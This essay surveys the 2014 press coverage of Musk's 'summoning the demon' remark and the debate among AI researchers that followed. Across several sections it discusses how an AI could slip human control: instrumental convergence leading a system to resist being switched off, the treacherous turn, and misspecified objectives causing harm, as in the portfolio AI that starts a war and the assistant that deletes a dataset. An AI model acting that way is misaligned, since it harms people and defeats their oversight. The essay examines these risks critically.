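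McNamee's objection, in the Monitor, was that other problems mattered more. He had told CNBC that worrying about AI was "irrelevant" beside government surveillance and unwinnable wars, and that people might well pollute the earth beyond repair before AI worked. One of TechNewsWorld's analysts, Mukul Krishna of the consultancy Frost & Sullivan, argued that AI will always have limits because every computer can crash or catch a virus. He also wanted a manual override, but that is the kind of safeguard that fails in Musk's story, and Krishna didn't explain why it would work against a machine that had foreseen it.

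TechNewsWorld was the only one of the ten to explain the theory behind the worry. It summarised Bostrom's two theses and illustrated instrumental convergence with a science-fiction plot in which machines built to protect wildlife join machines built to cut greenhouse gases, and together they get rid of people because people are in the way. It also claimed that Musk began his warnings after reading Bostrom's 2012 paper, but he had recommended Bostrom's later book.

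Williams wrote that Musk "does back up his points" and, to explain his fear, quoted him on machines that improve themselves. Williams did not mention that the words, which Geier had reported two weeks earlier, came from the Vanity Fair conference. A reader of only one of the other eight reports would have learned that a famous businessman was afraid of AI, but very little about why.

### Satan, Iron Man and Ebola

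Halloween fell a week after the talk, and reporters played on the timing. CNET's Eric Mack wrote of Musk's "spooky speech" and wondered whether he was anticipating the week's costumes. The Daily Dot told readers to get their hooded robes and blood chalices ready for a trip to the woods to contact Skynet, the military network in the *Terminator* films. Williams admitted that the headline about Satan was a tease. ITPro's *Elon Musk describes AI as 'summoning the devil'* replaced "demon" with "devil" in its headline and opening but kept "demon" in the quotation further down.

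Some of the jokes missed the point of Musk's story. In *Elon Musk warns MIT students against 'summoning the demon' of AI*, Edelstein compared AI researchers to "pentagram-brandishing Satanists", who would be unlikely to carry holy water. A Slashdot reader understood the holy water as a safety measure, objecting that nobody uses it to summon a demon, though a moat of it around the pentagram might help keep one in. Charisma News, a Christian outlet, relied on the Daily Mail for its report and included no jokes or theological comment.

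Reporters also liked to compare Musk with Tony Stark, the inventor who becomes Iron Man in the Marvel films. The Monitor opened with Stark's warnings about weapons in the wrong hands, and Silicon Republic asked where Iron Man would be without J.A.R.V.I.S., his loyal AI program. The comparison was flattering, and it made Musk sound like an authority on any technology. The Independent said his warning had "particular weight" because of his record, and listed PayPal, Tesla, SpaceX and his plan for the Hyperloop. None of these showed that he knew much about AI. The same report discussed Google's purchase of DeepMind but didn't mention that Musk had invested in the company, which was a better reason to listen to him.

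Before the demon remark, Geier had already begun his report on the Vanity Fair conference with HAL, Skynet and the machines of *The Matrix*. Several reports of the MIT talk repeated Musk's reply about HAL and the puppy dog, and eTeknix used a picture from *Terminator 2*. Williams explained that Musk meant "Skynet-level AI", which could cause havoc "in the wrong hands". But in Musk's analogy nobody can control the demon, including the man with the pentagram, and a reader who took the danger to be misuse would have missed this.

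An International Business Times headline told readers to forget ISIS and Ebola, two of the biggest news stories that month. Musk mentioned neither in his answer. He had invited a ranking like this by calling AI the biggest threat, but the headline compared a possible future danger with emergencies that were already killing people. The article doesn't note that those emergencies could be much more urgent than AI without being existential threats.

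### What readers argued about

People who comment on forums are a poor sample of the public. Slashdot and the operating-systems site OSNews (2014) attract programmers, and people go to Democratic Underground for politics. Still, the commenters often raised questions that the reporters had skipped.

The first commenter on Slashdot's page asked whether people should fear powerful computers because "Mikey lost control of the mops and brooms", a reference to Mickey Mouse as the sorcerer's apprentice in Disney's *Fantasia*. The jibe is fair in that an old story proves nothing about computers, but the broom was a bad choice for mocking the worry because Wiener had used the same story to support it. Another reader replied that an intelligent machine would want to thrive and so would compete with people for resources, and asked what was irrational about recommending caution.

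A better argument on Slashdot was about motives. One reader argued that people fight because billions of years of evolving to compete for scarce resources have made them see each other as threats. A machine without that history would have no such drive unless somebody put it there. Someone answered that a system able to rewrite its own program might change its motives by accident. The first reader replied that it might just as easily break its own main loop or its ability to recognise objects. Another pointed out that humans had wiped out the dodo and the passenger pigeon through hunting, and countless other species by destroying their habitats. This last reply seems the strongest, because it doesn't require hostility or an accident, only a capable species pursuing other goals. It resembles Bostrom's argument about resources, although the reader didn't mention him.

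Someone who had worked on AI 20 years earlier opened the OSNews thread by claiming that only a sentient thing can be evil and that anything else that goes wrong is a software bug. A reader replied that a machine could conclude, without malice, that people are ruining the environment and remove 99.99% of them, and that the outcome would be the same whether anyone called it evil or a bug. Another reader suggested pulling the plug, and someone responded that computers might one day design other computers whose circuits no engineer understood. One contributor didn't want a machine as clever as a person and would have settled for one with the intelligence of a Border collie.

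Readers criticized Musk's call for regulation more harshly than his demon comparison. On Slashdot, one reader said that limits on AI would leave the work to hobbyists and terrorists, and that it would be better to build a protective AI first. Another wanted to wait for a legislature whose members could tell Guyana from Guinea, and said that until then any robot that could kill people should be bolted to the floor. A Democratic Underground member complained that Musk wanted the government to "butt out" when he was selling cars but wanted red tape for other people's inventions.

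Others thought Musk had chosen the wrong danger. One member of Democratic Underground called climate change a far greater threat and noted that Musk was himself planning a self-driving Tesla. Several people there and on Slashdot were more worried about jobs. One imagined banks setting an AI to maximise their profits until it ruined the world economy, and conceded that this would be like summoning a demon, with human greed behind it. Another contributor on Slashdot asked Musk to give some of his billions to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

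### Why the demon became the story

The talk also included news about SpaceX. Musk gave the company at best even odds of landing a rocket booster on a floating platform at the next attempt, and 80 to 90 per cent odds of succeeding within a year. MIT News lists two press mentions, from the Boston outlets BetaBoston and WBUR, and both are about space. *Elon Musk interviewed at MIT AeroAstro Centennial event* (Payne, 2014) quotes Mashable's report that most of the questions were about space travel until the one on AI, when "things got a bit spooky".

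The remark's wording only partly explains the attention it got, because Musk produced other good phrases. SpacePolicyOnline quoted him as saying that even crack cocaine, already packed on pallets on Mars, would not be worth bringing back to Earth. That joke was about freight costs, whereas the demon remark described a threat to everybody and needed no explanation. Mashable's Adario Strange, quoted by Bednar, thought Musk had invoked the thing that even people with little interest in technology fear most. Strange also found the metaphor startling because it came from "such an accomplished technologist".

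Musk's earlier warnings also helped the remark get attention. In CNET, Mack presented it as the latest escalation and wrote that, to his knowledge, Musk had never before compared AI to something supernatural. The warning also made a better story coming from Musk than from a philosopher, because he sold clever machines himself. Silicon Republic noted that weeks earlier he had unveiled a Tesla that could read road signs and park itself.

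The answer was also easy to report because it takes up a few lines and makes sense without the rest of the talk, whereas a report on reusable rockets has to explain some engineering. Emerj found that MIT's video had far fewer views than many of the articles about it, so most people who knew the remark had probably never seen Musk deliver it. A year later, Emerj called the remark "over-quoted" in *This Might Be the Real Tragedy About Elon Musk's Fears* and guessed that regular TechCrunch readers had come across it three times.

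Institutes that study dangers to humanity shared the coverage with little comment. CSER posted Musk's answer with a link to the full talk. The Oxford Martin School reposted The Independent's report, which did not mention regulation but cited Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute on mass unemployment and surveillance. The school may have chosen the article because it cited an Oxford researcher. The Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom worked, listed the headline on its own site under the date 16 December 2015, nearly fourteen months after the talk.

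## Why did many AI researchers reject the remark, and what did its defenders reply?

The first reports of Musk's remark quoted almost no one who built AI systems, but within three weeks researchers began replying in essays and interviews. Most critics responded to Musk's warnings in general, usually together with Stephen Hawking's, and only a few mentioned the demon. They objected that the danger was too remote to work on, that intelligence does not bring hostile aims, that alarm harms the field, and that Musk was no expert.

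Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook, gave the most careful replies. He accepted much of what the critics said, and his case for worrying is quite different from Musk's image of a demon.

### Too far off to work on

On 10 November 2014, 17 days after the MIT talk, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published an essay telling everyone to relax. Brooks had directed MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, and his previous company, iRobot, made the Roomba vacuum cleaner. The essay, which Robohub reposted the next day as *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". Brooks addressed prominent people "who are in tech but not AI" and did not mention Musk or the demon, but the technology site Motherboard presented the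 essay as an answer to Musk and Hawking.

Brooks thought people were mistaking progress in one part of AI for progress in all of it. Deep learning, in which a program learns to sort things from many examples, could tell whether a picture showed a cat. But the program didn't know what a cat is, or that cats have more in common with dogs than with salamanders, and it had no goals. He thought the Roomba had perhaps more will of its own than any other robot in the world. When its sensor detects dirt rattling in the suction system, it circles the spot until the rattling dies down. But it treats a person like any other obstacle, and it doesn't know that houses exist.

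Brooks argued that a malevolent machine would need an intention to do harm, a direct understanding of the world, hands or tools better than people's, and enough insight into people to outwit them. He thought each of these was much harder to achieve than getting a winged aircraft to land on a branch like a bird, which had taken engineers over a century. He predicted that, with spectacular luck, AI would have the intentionality of a lizard in 30 years.

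Brooks described the machines of 2014 fairly, but his description is poor support for his dates. He cited a report by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala on 95 predictions of human-level AI since 1950. Experts' predictions looked no different from anyone else's, and people in every decade tended to predict that it would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Brooks concluded that nobody knows when it will arrive, which counts against his own estimate of centuries as much as against the five to ten years in Musk's deleted comment on Edge.org.

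Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, made the best-known version of the objection. In an interview for the news site Fusion, now online as Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he doesn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he doesn't work on overpopulation on Mars. People might be dying of pollution there in a few hundred years, he said, but "it's just not productive to work on that right now". The interview appears to date from late February 2015, since Robohub's *The case against killer robots* (2015) linked to it on the 27th. The interviewer brought up Musk and Hawking, but Ng names neither in his quoted answers, and nobody mentions the demon.

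Ng had a technical reason for thinking human-level AI was distant. Translation software like Baidu's had been trained on practically every text available in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet it still translated worse than people who had seen a fraction of that. He inferred that people learn in a quite different way, which researchers had yet to find. He was more worried about jobs, and Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported that he said so again in March 2016 when he repeated the Mars comparison at a conference. In a written answer, *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, Ng added that nobody had even landed on Mars yet.

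The comparison depends on assumptions that themselves need proof. Crowding on Mars would build up slowly and visibly, and the settlers could deal with it when it came. People who worry about superintelligence doubt that any of this is true of AI. A contributor to the forum thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI") pointed out that Ng had chosen a problem that would plainly be absurd to work on now, and had not asked whether early work on AI might be worth doing even if it was unproductive at first.

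Russell replied partly with a historical example. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the world's leading nuclear physicist, called the idea of getting energy out of atoms "moonshine". The next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell told this story in November 2014, in a comment on the Edge.org conversation about "The Myth of AI", and again two years later in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, written with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale. Dafoe and Russell drew the lesson that it is unwise to bet against human ingenuity. The story shows that an eminent scientist can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but not how often this happens, since few people retell the cases in which the scientist was right. Russell claimed only that a convincing argument for a more than infinitesimal possibility was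 enough to justify concern, not that the story proved anything about AI.

Russell also replied that preparation takes time. Nuclear fusion researchers treat containing the reaction as part of their job, and he thought AI researchers would come to see control the same way. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) disagreed with Musk about the pace of AI. It put human-level AI later than most AI scientists did and did not accept that AI progresses exponentially in general. It still argued that research should start, because a good outcome would probably take several decades of work, as with climate change.

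Even if human-level AI is probably far off, delaying work on how to control it can add risk. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, used to say that human-level AI would take between five and five hundred years, according to the computer scientist David McAllester. Suppose that every year in that range is equally likely, and that learning to control such a system takes 30 years. If the work starts at once, the chance that AI arrives before it is finished is 25 in 495, or about 5%. If people wait 30 years to start, the chance is 55 in 495, or about 11%. Waiting therefore adds six percentage points to the risk of being unprepared, even though the average arrival date in this example is about 250 years away. The numbers are only an illustration, and someone who thinks that early work would be useless will see no harm in waiting.

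Ng's better argument, which he made to Fusion, was that evil AI was so far away that he did not know how to work on it productively. Russell answered that the problem of giving machines the right objectives already arises with fairly unintelligent systems that operate among people, so there was something to study. The World Economic Forum article likewise pointed to lists of research that people could begin at once. Neither reply guarantees that work done in 2015 would apply to the machines people eventually built. It was therefore reasonable to doubt that early research would be useful, but Musk could still have been right about the danger.

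### Intelligence without hostile aims

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, argued in a December 2014 essay that the popular picture of AI disaster "equates intelligence with autonomy". He said it assumes that a clever computer will have a will of its own, which is like expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. University of Washington's *It’s Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014) prints the main passages, including his observation that software at the time could not pass a fourth-grade science test. The essay opens with Musk's August post comparing AI with nuclear weapons, according to a copy in The Dragon's Tales' *TIme to Talk Intelligently About AI* (2014), so Etzioni was not answering the demon remark in it.

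Etzioni (2017) did answer it nearly three years later, in *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?*, a lecture at the Stevens Institute of Technology. He began by quoting Musk on the demon and the existential threat, then distinguished intelligence from autonomy. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, was highly intelligent in one narrow way but had almost no autonomy. It could choose a move, but it could not decide to play a different game, and it had no awareness of having won. Computer viruses have little intelligence but high autonomy, and they do damage because they copy themselves from machine to machine without anyone's help. Etzioni's human example of high autonomy with low intelligence was a group of teenagers drinking on a Saturday night.

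The distinction between intelligence and autonomy is a good one, and it removes one bad reason for fear, the idea that a program will develop its own plans once it is clever enough. But it describes the programs of 2017, and it doesn't show that people would keep the two separate. People made computer viruses autonomous on purpose, and a company that wanted a machine to run a business or a laboratory would have an obvious reason to let it act without asking permission at each step.

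Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory, argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that the impulse to dominate comes from evolution. Animals that had to survive developed such an instinct, but nobody needs to build one into a machine. In a 2015 passage quoted by Scientific American, the psychologist Steven Pinker complained that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He suggested that AI might just as well develop along female lines, able to solve problems but with no wish to conquer anyone.

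Russell had already answered in his comment on Edge.org in November 2014. He too found arguments about machines spontaneously becoming conscious and evil unconvincing, but he complained that many contributors had replied to those and ignored the better ones. MIRI made the same complaint four days after the conversation appeared, in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014), and guessed that some participants had not had time to read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Russell's own concern was "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions" in pursuit of a misspecified goal, the problem Wiener had described in 1960.

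He argued more generally that if a system tries to get the best score it can, and the score depends on only some of the variables it sets, it will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result.

A program might divide 100 units of water between a farm, which gets x, and a river, which gets y, so that x + y = 100. Its score is the size of the harvest. Here n is 2 and k is 1, because the harvest depends on x alone. If every extra unit of water increases the harvest, the best choice is x = 100 and y = 0, and the river runs dry. This requires no hostility to the river, because the score doesn't count the water left there. Russell wrote "often" because this doesn't always happen. If the harvest is largest at 60 units, the program will stop there and the river will keep 40. The damage a bad objective can do also depends on the program's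 abilities, since a program that can find and divert all the water can do far more damage than one that can divert only five units.

This argument answers both Etzioni's calculator comparison and Pinker's objection about alpha males, because a machine doesn't need a will or a wish to rule to be dangerous. Russell's reply to LeCun about survival is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that a system with a task to finish needs no survival instinct to resist being switched off. LeCun could fairly answer that engineers don't have to build systems that pursue a goal so persistently.

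An example in Etzioni's lecture supports Russell. Etzioni imagined telling a voice assistant to reduce the use of his hard drive. It deletes a dataset that took years to assemble, along with a funding proposal and every copy of it. Etzioni meant to show that machines lack common sense, and he was right, but the assistant also did what Russell described. It pursued an objective that left out nearly everything its owner cared about, without rebelling or choosing a goal for itself. The two men therefore agreed on how a machine could do harm by obeying, but differed on how likely machines were to become powerful enough for this to threaten everybody.

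In a question and answer session reported in City A.M.'s *Facebook’s AI chief says intelligent machines are not a threat to humanity*, LeCun allowed that AI might become an existential threat but said that "we would have to be very stupid to let that happen". He thought people smart enough to build superhuman machines would probably avoid such a mistake. At MIT, Musk had asked for oversight so that "we don't do something very foolish". Both men thought a disaster would take foolishness, but LeCun expected less of it from clever people. Musk's story is about a man who is sure he has taken adequate precautions, so LeCun's confidence comes closer than the other objections to contradicting what Musk said.

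LeCun's reply depends on people recognising the mistake before they make it, or in time to correct it. Dafoe and Russell saw the risk in the unpredictable and possibly irreversible consequences of deploying a system more intelligent than the people who set its objectives. Bostrom's "treacherous turn" is one way even clever people could miss such a mistake until it was too late.

### Harm to the field

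Several critics thought that the warnings did damage. Lanier (2014), in *The Myth Of AI*, made the broadest case. He accused both people who welcome superhuman machines and people who fear them of adding religious ideas to a technical subject, such as a coming end of days and a new, supremely powerful being. Lanier was answering news reports of comments by Musk and Hawking, and the report linked in the introduction by Edge.org's editor, John Brockman, dates from June 2014, before the MIT talk. Lanier may also have had that talk in mind, since he spoke about two weeks after it, but he never mentions the demon.

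Lanier's first complaint was that inflated claims for AI lead to disappointment and then to an "AI winter", when funding dries up, start-ups fail and researchers lose their jobs. He also thought the mythology hid the people whose work makes AI possible. Translation programs depended on new examples scraped daily from millions of human translators, who were not paid for them. Lanier compared this to building pyramids for a god when the real beneficiaries are the priests.

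Lanier also argued that fear of AI distracts people from more practical dangers. If someone works out how to print cheap drones that kill, he argued, it makes little difference whether terrorists, teenagers or an algorithm sends them out, because the drones do the killing and society has to find a way to stop them spreading. This is sensible advice about drones, but it works less well for a system that can act through many channels, because no single device would be the obvious one to control. Russell, commenting on the same site, mentioned such a system, connected to the internet, to billions of screens and to most of the world's infrastructure.

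In Popular Science's *Why Artificial Intelligence Will Not Obliterate Humanity* (2015), Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, warned that alarm about AI confuses the public and may put off investors and students. He also warned that "crazy people" who believed the claims might target AI researchers. Bengio has since become one of the most prominent people warning about AI, but his fear for researchers' safety did not depend on whether the warnings were true.

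The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, made the same complaint through its annual Luddite Award, which goes to what it considers the year's worst opposition to technology. ITIF (2015) published ten nominees on 21 December 2015, among them "alarmists" about an AI apocalypse, campaigners for a ban on "killer robots", states that restricted automatic licence-plate readers, and Wyoming, for outlawing citizen science. The public voted for a month, and ITIF (2016) announced on 19 January that the alarmists had won with 27% of the vote.

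ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, said that hardly anybody invested as much as Musk in advancing AI research, including safety research, but that "inflammatory comments about 'summoning the demon'" took everyone two steps back. He conceded that neither Musk nor Hawking was personally a Luddite, but argued that frightening the public and policymakers would reduce support for research, and that the economy would lose productivity, jobs and higher wages.

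Journalists found the award easy to mock. Blum, in *The People Calling Elon Musk a Luddite Are Trolling the Future*, contrasted it with Musk's work on rockets and electric cars. That was a little unfair, since Atkinson would soon acknowledge that work too. Blum also linked the nomination to a July 2015 letter against autonomous weapons, the subject of ITIF's other AI category. Gizmodo instead linked it to the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind a January 2015 open letter on AI, and objected to calling people neo-Luddites because they had warned about a risk.

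A better reply to the economic argument comes from Dafoe and Russell, who were answering a similar complaint from Etzioni. They compared it to accusing nuclear engineers of forgetting about cheap electricity because they study meltdowns. An engineer can want the electricity and still try to prevent a meltdown. They added that Bostrom himself expected enormous benefits if people can control AI. The comparison works against the claim that people who worry about AI ignore its benefits, but it is less effective against Atkinson, who was predicting how the public would react. People might turn against nuclear power because they keep hearing about meltdowns, even from engineers who support it.

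People could have checked Atkinson's prediction, and ITIF's announcement gives no example of an investor or a government that cut its support for AI because of Musk. *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again* (Vanian, 2017) reports that Google, Facebook and Tesla were competing for the best AI researchers by July 2017. Companies might have invested still more without the warnings, but it is hard to see much sign that the warnings discouraged investment.

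Vanian was reporting on the most public quarrel of the period. On Sunday 23 July 2017, Mark Zuckerberg was answering questions live on Facebook. According to IBTimes UK's *Mark Zuckerberg calls Elon Musk's 'doomsday' warnings about artificial intelligence 'irresponsible'*, a viewer mentioned an interview in which Musk had named AI as his largest fear, and asked what Zuckerberg thought. Zuckerberg said that he was optimistic and did not understand people who "try to drum up these doomsday scenarios", which he called negative and "in some ways" irresponsible. He didn't name Musk, and the question was about Musk's fears in general. Those fears had returned to the news that month, when Musk told American governors that AI was the greatest risk facing civilisation.

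Two days later, Musk replied on Twitter that he had discussed the subject with Zuckerberg and that Zuckerberg's understanding of it was "limited". That evening Zuckerberg published a post about what AI could do for health care and self-driving cars, and mentioned that a paper from Facebook's researchers had won an award. In this exchange, neither man made an argument about whether people could control a system more capable than themselves. Vanian pointed out that both had businesses that depended on AI.

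Musk did have an argument, which he made through an example in a Werner Herzog documentary and again, in a similar form, to the governors. As Vanian quotes it, an investor tells an AI to do nothing but maximise the value of a portfolio, and the AI decides that the best way is to bet against consumer companies, buy shares in arms manufacturers and start a war. As in the spam filter example, the harm comes from an objective that left out everything else. Vanian took the example as a warning about AI "used unethically", but the investor only wants to make money, as investors generally do.

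### What the experts thought

Many critics began by pointing out that Musk did not work in AI. In May 2015 the writer Ramez Naam wrote in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* that, to his knowledge, none of Musk, Hawking and Bill Gates had worked substantially with AI. He quoted researchers who disagreed with them, starting with Etzioni. On Edge.org, Brooks (2016) also complained in *Artificial Intelligence* of endless news stories about the opinions of eminent scientists and engineers "who do not work in the field". Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning professor at the University of Washington, said in 2017 that many researchers had tried to educate Musk about real and imaginary dangers, but that none of it had "made a dent". The dinner at Zuckerberg's house in November 2014 was presumably one of these attempts.

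These criticisms of Musk's qualifications were not specific to the demon remark, but they were a reasonable answer to newspapers that had treated his success with rockets as a qualification to speak about AI. They count against the warning itself only if qualified people disagreed with it, and in 2016 Etzioni tried to find out whether they did.

That March, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, who are honoured for long and significant contributions to the field. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the survey quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked a single question: "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Eighty fellows (41%) replied.

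| Answer | Share of replies | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in MIT Technology Review on 20 September 2016. He treated anything more than 25 years away as "beyond the foreseeable horizon", so he counted 92.5% of the fellows as agreeing with him, and he concluded that few experts believed AI was a threat to humanity. The article was about Bostrom's book, not Musk, but BioEdge, a bioethics site, presented the poll as the experts' verdict on a book that Musk had endorsed.

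Dafoe and Russell replied that the poll was about when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it was a threat. A person can expect it in 40 years and still be very worried about it. Russell was worried himself, but he had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey, so Etzioni had counted him among the experts who saw no threat. Bostrom would have belonged in the same group, since he thought the experts in his own surveys gave too little weight to late dates. Dafoe and Russell added that the same replies would have supported a headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligent AI inevitable.

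This criticism refutes Etzioni's conclusion, but the poll is still useful evidence of when experts expected superintelligence. None of the fellows who responded expected it within ten years, and only six expected it within 25. The respondents probably thought the timetable in Musk's Edge.org comment was much too short, but this isn't certain because a system could be dangerous without being superintelligent. The views of the other 113 fellows are unclear.

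Dafoe and Russell preferred an earlier survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller, which had asked about consequences. They reported that more than half of the most-cited AI researchers who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. But only 31% of the people approached across all the survey's groups took part, and the most willing to answer were delegates to a conference on AGI, who might be expected to take the idea seriously. Although the finding about consequences comes from the most-cited researchers, worried people may have been more willing to reply in that group too. The survey shows that a substantial number of experts saw a real chance of a bad outcome, but not that they agreed with Musk that AI was the biggest existential threat.

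Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He maintained that statements about risk should rest on data and that his article had offered some, and he agreed with his critics that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He also apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump. He had already apologised to Bostrom by e-mail, and Bostrom had accepted.

In May 2015, Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, replied to Naam's article and similar ones by listing prominent AI researchers who had made strong statements about superintelligence or its risks. Besides Russell and McAllester, he named Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind; Richard Sutton, co-author of the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning (a method of training by reward); and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who called Russell's concerns reasonable. He also listed two founders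 of the field, I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Turing had written that people should at some stage expect machines to take control.

The list refutes the claim that no real expert was worried. It can't show how common the worry was, because Alexander chose the names, just as the articles he was criticising had chosen theirs. Some of the researchers on it weren't alarmed. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, expected machines to surpass people by 2050 and looked forward to it, because he regarded them as humanity's heirs. Alexander's criterion was strong views about either a coming "singularity", the point at which machines outrun human intelligence, or extreme risk, and some researchers had strong views only about the singularity.

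Alexander also argued that the sceptics and the worriers mostly agreed. Both thought that a few bright people should study the problem and that nobody should panic or ban research. He quoted LeCun, who considered an AI uprising very unlikely and very distant but still wanted people to think about it and design precautions, much as bioethics panels had done before genetic engineering became widespread. The two camps still disagreed about whether the problem could wait. People can deal with trouble as it appears if AI improves gradually, but they have to prepare in advance if it might improve very suddenly. Alexander thought that many of the researchers who dismissed the risk had not considered sudden improvement. In a later survey that Slate Star Codex discussed, 70% of the experts judged that Russell's argument pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, and only 5% put it among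 the most important in the field, which fits Alexander's picture of broad but mild agreement.

### Objections to the demon itself

A few critics objected to the metaphor itself. *Don't Fear Artificial Intelligence*, a Slate essay that Subrealism (2014) reposted on 16 November, accused Musk of describing technology in "mystical, alarmist, and metaphorical terms". It argued that he had abandoned the science behind his own cars for what the astronomer Carl Sagan called the "demon-haunted world". Many people already find computers bewildering, the essay said, and talk of demons makes it harder for them to understand the technology and for politicians to regulate it well. The essay agreed with Musk that scientists and policymakers should work together on the risks, but argued that his metaphor undermined this proposal. His defenders don't seem to have had a good answer to that objection.

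In *What AI needs is a dose of realism*, an interview by Webb (2017), Etzioni called summoning the demon "really religious imagery". He placed Musk and Bostrom at one extreme and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, a great optimist about AI, at the other, and said none of them had the data to support their conclusions. He wanted people to measure what AI can do, and said his six-year-old was a lot smarter than AlphaGo because the child could more or less cross the street.

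Measurement would have improved the debate, but nobody can collect data on superintelligent systems before they exist, and waiting for data is risky if the first failure might leave no chance to recover. Etzioni's criticism is stronger against Musk, who offered the MIT audience a story and no argument, than against Bostrom, whose philosophical reasoning people could examine and dispute step by step.

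Other attacks were closer to jokes. A Popular Science article on Gates's fears assured readers that AI researchers were not installing "firewalled summoning chambers". Brooks, as Etzioni quoted him, advised anyone worried about the Terminator to close the door. His point was presumably that robots of the time could barely open one, but that matters only if the danger has to come from a walking robot. Musk's jibe at Zuckerberg's understanding of AI offered even less of an argument.

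Russell and the others defended the worry without using the image of a demon. Russell listed arguments from "evil intent" among the unconvincing ones. Dafoe and Russell blamed the media for the idea that the risk comes from "spontaneous malevolent consciousness". According to the World Economic Forum article, people need not fear an AI that wakes up and wants to destroy them, since an AI could kill them as a side effect of doing something else. For stories, Russell used the genie and the sorcerer's apprentice, as Wiener had, and added King Midas.

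Etzioni's and Pinker's objections therefore weakened the demon image most, because a demon is hostile and a badly instructed machine need not be. Brooks and Ng disputed the underlying claim that the danger was serious enough to deserve attention now, and so did LeCun when he trusted people not to be very stupid. Their objections would have applied whatever image Musk had used.

Musk's call for regulation divided people along different lines. ArtsJournal's *Why Elon Musk And Other Big Thinkers Are Worried* describes regulatory oversight as anathema to Silicon Valley, and Russell did not support Musk on this point either. He wrote in 2014 that nobody in the field was asking for regulation of basic research, which seemed to him infeasible and misdirected. He wanted researchers to change the field's goals instead. By 2017 Etzioni, the critic, was proposing rules for applications of AI, such as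 cars, toys and household robots, but not for research. Every AI system would have an "impregnable" off switch, the equivalent of the holy water in Musk's story. Companies would be responsible for what their AI did, and programs would have to disclose that they were not people.

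## How did the remark pass into public discussion of AI risk?

People had been arguing in public about uncontrollable machines for years before Musk spoke at MIT. In April 2000, Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wrote in Wired that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans an endangered species, and proposed giving up some kinds of research. In 2009, a front-page story in The New York Times discussed a meeting of computer scientists about the long-term future of AI (Fast and Horvitz, 2016, *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*). James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* came out in October 2013, and within three months writers had discussed it in The New Yorker, Scientific American and The Washington Post.

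The closest predecessor to Musk's warning was an article Stephen Hawking wrote with Stuart Russell and two physicists, Frank Wilczek and Max Tegmark, published in The Independent on 1 May 2014. A University of Nottingham blog traces the article to the release of *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about AI. The four warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be the worst mistake in history. They thought the world was treating AI more or less as if aliens had sent word that they would arrive in a few decades and people had replied that they would leave the lights on.

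By October 2014, newspaper readers could already have read that machines might escape human control, from authors who included a leading AI researcher. Musk went further by ranking AI above other dangers and asking for oversight. His image of summoning a demon was also easy to remember and repeat.

A University of Georgia newsletter article, *Super-AI years away, if ever, but people still worry* (2015), called Musk "arguably the person who touched off the flurry of recent articles". But it also listed other reasons why people noticed AI in 2014: phones and other products had begun to understand speech and translate languages, and Google and Facebook had bought a string of AI and robotics companies. A World Economic Forum article from December 2014 attributed the "buzzing" in the media to Musk, Hawking and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The book's effect is hard to separate from Musk's, since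 he had recommended it to his followers in August.

### Hawking, Puerto Rico and the open letter

On 2 December 2014 Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he was answering a question about his new speech system, which learned how he thought and suggested the words he might want next. He said that a machine able to match people would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, while slow biological evolution held humans back. Further down, the article cited Musk's warning about "our biggest existential threat" but left out his demon comparison and his qualifier "probably".

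Hawking had published the worry in May, so he didn't get it from Musk. The publicity that autumn may have made the BBC keener to lead with it, but that is a guess.

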